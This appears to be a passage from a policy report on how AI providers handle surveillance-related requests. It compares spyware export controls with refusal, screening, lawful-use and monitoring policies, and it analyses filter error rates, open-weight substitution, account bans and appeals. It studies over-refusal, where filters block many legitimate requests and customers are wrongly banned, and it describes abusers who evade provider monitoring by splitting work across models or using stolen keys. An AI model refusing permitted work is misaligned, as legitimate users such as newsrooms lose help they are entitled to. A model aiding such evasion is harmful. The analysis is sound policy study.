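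The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware in March 2022. NSO told the committee that it had sold to 22 agencies in 14 EU member states and had ended its contracts in two of those states. The inquiry, which finished in 2023, concluded that Poland's government had used Pegasus as part of a system for watching its opponents and critics. Citizen Lab found that the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's election campaign, had been hacked 33 times in 2019. The committee also criticised Hungary, Greece and Spain, and complained that governments had cited national security as a reason not to answer its questions.

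Poland had elections, courts and a parliament in 2019, so the inquiry poses a problem for the view that elected governments can be left to decide. Voters removed the government in 2023, and prosecutors have since brought charges, but the vote came four years after the hacking. A politician who spies on the opposition's campaign also interferes with the election that is supposed to hold him to account.

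The inquiry's findings give equally little reason to rely on suppliers. NSO had the right to refuse all 14 countries, but it apparently ended two contracts only after the abuses had become public. Paragon, which makes the spyware Graphite, did somewhat better in Italy. It says it cut off its Italian customers in 2025 after the government declined its offer to help find out whether anyone had used Graphite on the journalist Francesco Cancellato. Italian officials dispute this account, and Paragon acted only after WhatsApp had warned the people targeted.

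The committee wanted member states to meet several conditions before their agencies used spyware again, including full investigations of past abuse and national laws that satisfied European court rulings. Under such a test, an agency's access would depend on whether an independent judge approves each target and knows which tool the agency will use, whether an inspector can read the logs, and whether the person watched ever finds out and can sue. Being in a democracy would not be enough. One agency in a country may pass while another fails, but an AI provider's country list admits or excludes all of a country's agencies together.

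Anthropic's contract limited surveillance of Americans but gave people in other countries no such protection, and it allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Export controls, by contrast, were meant to protect people in the buyer's country and left citizens of the seller's country to domestic law.

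## Which requests to refuse, and from whom

An AI provider that wants to avoid helping with repression, at home or abroad, needs its own rules. It could adopt one of four policies:

- refuse certain tasks for everyone
- serve only customers it has screened
- permit whatever is lawful
- permit most work, monitor it, and close the accounts of customers who abuse it

In practice, providers mix these policies. Anthropic, for example, forbids some surveillance outright, adapts its rules for certain governments and bans the abusers it catches. But each policy resembles a different export measure and has different weaknesses, so it helps to assess them separately.

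### Four policies

A provider that refuses a task for everyone doesn't need to know who is asking. A police analyst gains nothing by posing as a reporter, because a real reporter would get the same answer. Outsiders can also check the policy by sending the same request from new accounts. Export control lists are similar in that they cover an interception system regardless of who wants to buy it. But an exporter can apply for a licence to sell a listed item, while a refused AI customer often has no way to request an exception. A list of refused tasks therefore has to be much shorter than a control list, and limited to tasks that hardly anyone needs for a good reason.

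Screening is better suited to tasks that are legitimate for one customer and dangerous for another. Since 2022, Britain has had an export rule of this kind, which lets it require a licence for unlisted items meant for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed country, or for companies that buy on their behalf. Bromley and Brockmann cite a British official who says Britain has used the rule on exports of several types of surveillance technology. They found no report of any EU state using Article 5, which depends on the buyer's intended use. One official's account is weak evidence, but an authority can usually find out who a buyer is more easily than what the buyer intends.

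AI customers are harder to screen than arms buyers because there are millions of them and somebody else may be using a customer's account. Anthropic found that criminals with suspected ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen AI access keys during their break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a check on the key's owner would have found nothing wrong.

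The best argument for permitting whatever is lawful is that legislatures and courts have more right than a company to decide what the police may do. This policy also lets customers know the rules in advance. The closest equivalent in export controls is the buyer's signed promise to use a tool only for approved purposes. However, a licensing authority can refuse a buyer whose promise it doubts, and it has reason to do so because the buyer's own law may permit repression.

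The law can also lag behind the technology in a democracy. Bondank (2026) makes this argument about the American company Flock in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. She writes that Flock promised to read number plates and built a system that can track dissenters. Under a lawful-use policy, an AI provider could help extend such a system until a legislature intervened.

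A provider that permits most work and monitors it inconveniences the fewest legitimate customers and can judge a pattern of behaviour over weeks. Italy's global licence similarly let Hacking Team sell to dozens of countries until the ministry changed its mind. The policy should work better for hosted AI, because the provider can see requests and cut off a customer within minutes. But the provider cannot take back software the customer already has. Monitoring also requires the provider to keep and read customers' data, which may worry a newspaper with a confidential source as much as a refusal would.

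### Six requests from five customers

The table applies these policies to six requests that differ only in the customer. In every case except the unknown account, the provider has confirmed who the customer is. The agency without oversight has no independent judge to approve its targets and no inspector to read its logs. The contractor is a private company that works for governments.

| Request | Police force with warrants | Agency without oversight | Contractor | Newspaper | Unknown account |
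|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link phone records to identities | Review | Refuse | Review | Ask | Refuse |
| Rank critics by influence | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Ask |
| Search public posts for threats | Help | Refuse | Review | Help | Ask |
| Match faces in a crowd | Review | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Run fake personas | Review | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Test a phone's security | Review | Defence only | Review | Help | Defence only |

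"Ask" means the model asks about the purpose and helps if the answer makes sense. "Review" means the provider's staff check documents before the model helps. "Defence only" means the model helps with finding spyware and fixing weaknesses, but not with breaking in.

Some of these answers are more permissive than current rules. Anthropic forbids face recognition and "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" when the person watched has not consented, so a police force would need a special contract for several of the uses these answers allow.

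A model can help police with phone records under a warrant, because the warrant names particular people or numbers and a reviewer can check that the police stay within it. It should refuse if the police upload the records of a whole network. A contractor has to name its client and should get the same answer as that client, which would have ruled out the work on Lakana 360. A newspaper can also have a good reason to identify phone numbers. Reporters on the Pegasus Project had to find out whose numbers were on their leaked list before anyone could examine the phones. The model should refuse if the newspaper plans to expose private people instead of contacting victims. It can help an unknown account with ordinary database work, but not with matching names to real people's numbers.

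**Critics.** A warrant makes no difference to a request to rank critics, because having a large audience is not evidence of a crime. A newspaper might rank the best-known opponents of a new tax to decide whom to interview, while a government could use the same ranking to decide whom to silence first. The Emirati operation described in Anthropic's report compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. The model's answer to the newspaper should change if the state owns the paper and it passes its lists to the security services. Its answer to the contractor could change if the client were a university that published only totals. An unknown account may be a company that wants to know which reviewers of its products matter, so the model should ask who the critics are.

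**Threats.** Police can prevent a shooting by reading public posts, and in many countries they don't need a warrant. The danger is in what counts as a threat. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the June OpenAI report that exposed the data-centre campaign, describes a user in China who wanted a system to collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but did not suggest how to collect it. Storage advice is easy to find elsewhere, but the user had described the purpose, so the model had good grounds to refuse that part too.

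A provider could test any customer's definition by checking a sample of the posts the customer's search flags. The work can continue if most of them threaten violence against a person or place, but it should stop if most are jokes and complaints about the government, even when the customer is a police force with warrants. An agency without oversight could qualify for help if a court or inspector began to check such samples.

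Using face recognition to find one person in a crowd means scanning everyone's face. In a hypothetical example, software that wrongly matches one face in 1,000 would pick out 50 innocent people in a crowd of 50,000. Police have a strong case for searching recorded video for a bombing suspect with a judge's order, but not for searching a demonstration live. The review should end in a refusal unless independent tests show a low error rate on similar footage and the police delete the faces that don't match.

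The newspaper's request is a hard case, because the paper might want to identify an officer who beat a protester. A review might be justified if the paper were looking for one official on duty and an editor took responsibility. If the request came from an unknown account, the risk of helping a stalker would be too great.

**Personas.** Police officers sometimes pose as children online to catch abusers, so a reviewer could approve one persona for one authorised investigation. Hundreds of personas are much harder to justify. The Emirati operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. In the MEK case, users had Claude read roughly 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and then chat as him with his contacts, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. Newspapers also do undercover work, but an automated persona can deceive many people before an editor notices.

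The answer should change for any customer if the people on the other end know what they are talking to, as in an experiment they have agreed to join. A filter also has to allow for ordinary uses of the word "persona", such as its use in marketing for a description of a typical customer, which involves no deception.

Whether to help with a phone security request depends mainly on whether the phone's owner has agreed. A newspaper that suspects spyware on a reporter's phone should get help at once, because delay could expose a source. A contractor testing a client's phones should have written authorisation, which a reviewer can confirm with the client. Police need no special permission to test their own phones, but they need a warrant for a seized one. Anyone could later use a working attack against a journalist, so the agency and the unknown account should get only defensive help until they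 prove the owner has agreed.

Requests for face matching and fake personas should get nearly the same answer for every customer, so a provider could refuse both by default and leave a narrow exception for reviewed police work. It can't do that for requests to rank critics or link phone records, because the right answer varies more from one customer to the next.

### What a filter would block

A provider can't have its staff consider every request this carefully, so it has to start with an automatic filter. As an invented example, suppose it receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1 per cent are abusive. The filter catches 90 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. A second review of only the flagged requests confirms 90 per cent of the abusive ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the legitimate ones.

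| | Abusive | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked by the filter | 900 | 19,980 |
| Still blocked after the second review | 810 | 999 |

If the model refused everything the filter flagged, it would refuse about 22 legitimate requests for each abusive one. The second review allows 18,981 more legitimate requests and 90 more abusive ones, which is worthwhile for most tasks. But somebody has to review 20,880 requests, which at five minutes each would take 1,740 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

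Even after the second review, more than half of the blocked requests are legitimate. The provider could still justify refusing them if the possible harm were serious. But it should not close an account on this evidence alone, because losing an account hurts a customer far more than being refused one answer.

The second review might also do worse than these numbers indicate, because a harmless request that looks suspicious to a filter may also look suspicious to a person reading the same words. The reviewer needs new information, such as the customer's other work or a document from the customer.

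A model can learn more about a request by asking the customer a question, which an honest customer can answer in perhaps a minute. This helps most when the answer narrows the task, for example when a customer replies that the phones to be tested belong to her own newsroom and she only wants to know if they are infected. If one particular answer is enough to get help with everything, asking helps least, because liars will soon learn to give that answer.

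The results also depend heavily on how common abuse is. In Anthropic's sample of conversations from October 2026, about 0.002 per cent broke its election rules. At that rate, the same filter would block more than 1,100 legitimate requests for each abusive one. If the provider instead applied the filter only to a narrow task for which one request in ten is abusive, it would correctly flag 90,000 out of 1,000,000 requests and wrongly flag 18,000, so 83 per cent of its flags would be right.

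A provider can reasonably refuse narrow tasks immediately if they attract a lot of abuse, such as compiling files on named dissidents. For broad tasks, such as writing software that handles phone records, the provider should help by default and send only the most suspicious projects to a reviewer.

### Refused users and open-weight models

A refused customer can turn to an open-weight model, and the best of these are not far behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months in general ability. The gap seems to be somewhat wider for cyber work:

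- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI testing institute, found that two recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models across a range of abilities.

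With a lag of four to eight months, the open models available in December 2026 should roughly match closed models released between April and August 2026. They can probably do much of what Claude did in Anthropic's misuse cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, though none of the lag estimates measures surveillance work.

Propaganda requires much less. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes a Russian network of fake news sites that generates text with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on machines it controls. Recorded Future (2025) identified two likely models, both based on the 8-billion-parameter version, which is small enough to run on a good desktop computer. Because CopyCop runs the models itself, no hosted provider can refuse its requests or close its account. Recorded Future found that, apart from a few such changes,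 the network's methods were broadly the same as before.

Some abusers keep using hosted models even though they could use open ones. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not determine why they had not used a Chinese model. The consultant in Bamako had a local model running inside Lakana 360 but still relied on Claude to build the platform. Both cases suggest that the hosted model was better or more convenient, and a refusal takes away that advantage. A user who switches to an open model has to find computing power, set up the model, and often accept weaker results.

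A refusal therefore hinders a requester most when one person or a small team depends on the model for months of difficult engineering, or for a language that nobody on the team speaks. It does little to hinder a well-staffed agency that wants short texts. The campaign against Takaichi, for example, went ahead without ChatGPT.

A refusal can also leave the provider with less information. OpenAI learned about that campaign's progress only because the user came back to have a report polished. If he had moved all his work to his own machines, OpenAI would have seen nothing more. This is a reason to investigate before closing an account, as long as the model refuses the harmful work in the meantime, but it does not justify continuing to help a security agency in order to watch what it does.

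OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding abusers who appeared to use several models. One Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. Users who divide their work this way can take only the refused step to another provider, which leaves each provider seeing only part of the project.

Legitimate users can switch to open models too. Many activists can use hosted models, so Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* goes too far when it argues that only open models allow activists to fight authoritarianism. But the claim is close to true for a reporter in Hong Kong, whom the leading American companies do not serve. A small newsroom will usually find it harder to run its own model than a ministry will, so refusing both can hurt the newsroom more.

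Governments could make open models scarcer, but China has not decided to do so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called in July for openness as well as security and control. If China restricted new releases, refusals by hosted models would matter more, but only gradually, because people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

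### Bans, appeals and shared warnings

Providers publish some figures on closed accounts, but these contain little information about surveillance. In the table, the 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the 2025 ban total comes from the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The 2025 appeal figures are also Anthropic's, as repeated by No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign site.

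| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, but Anthropic does not explain the increase or report bans separately for each rule. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as one reason for a ban, so many of these users may have done nothing abusive. Readers cannot learn anything about the 16 Iranian surveillance accounts from the total of 11.4 million.

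The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more carefully. At least 42,000 customers seem to have lost their accounts wrongly. If everyone banned in early 2026 had appealed and succeeded at the same rate, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because people who run hundreds of automated accounts have little reason to appeal for each one. But the published data can't narrow the range.

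More useful reports would divide bans by rule, by type of customer, and by whether a filter, an employee or an outside tip found the violation. They would also include the results of appeals for each rule. Providers could also have staff examine random samples of refused and permitted requests to estimate how often the model refuses legitimate users and how often it helps abusers. Those estimates could replace the invented numbers in the screening example. A provider with millions of customers can't argue, as the European Commission does, that detailed figures would identify individual companies, except perhaps for its government contracts.

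A banned Anthropic customer appeals by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form. No AI Lockout calls for every appeal to get a real review and a real reason. Providers can fairly object to explaining exactly how they detected someone. WhatsApp, for example, feared that NSO would learn from such details. But a provider could name the rule and the approximate dates of the conduct without revealing its methods. A reporter banned for testing samples of propaganda could then at least explain what she was doing. Someone who had no part in the original decision should read her explanation.

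Providers also need each other's information, because abusers move between them. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan marketer led to a ban at Anthropic, and OpenAI found a Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta. Anthropic shares technical signs of abuse with other companies and the authorities when it thinks this is appropriate. But these exchanges seem to depend on each company's judgement about what to pass on.

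Export authorities have a more regular system for sharing decisions. Wassenaar members tell each other about some of the licences they refuse, and Bromley and Brockmann report that EU states share all their approvals and refusals. One AI provider's refusal should not bind the others, just as one Wassenaar member's refusal does not bind the rest. If a warning automatically closed a customer's accounts everywhere, one company's mistake would ban that customer from most of the industry.

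Abusers could also plant false warnings. The Chinese law enforcement user described filing thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo's replies on X to get his account restricted, and OpenAI found that X had restricted it. The same user said officials had also forged documents from an American county court to persuade a social media company to remove content. A similar campaign could try to get a dissident banned from every major AI service.

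A shared warning should describe the evidence and how confident the sender is, and it should expire after a fixed period. The receiving company should investigate for itself before it bans anyone. If the customer wins an appeal, the company that sent the warning should tell everyone who received it.

None of these arrangements includes the people under surveillance. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports. But in a surveillance case the user is doing the watching, and the person in the dossier may not have an account or know the dossier exists. Outside researchers are more likely to find out, as All Eyes on Wagner did in the Central African Republic. Providers could give them a public channel for reporting suspected abuse and commit to answering within a fixed time.
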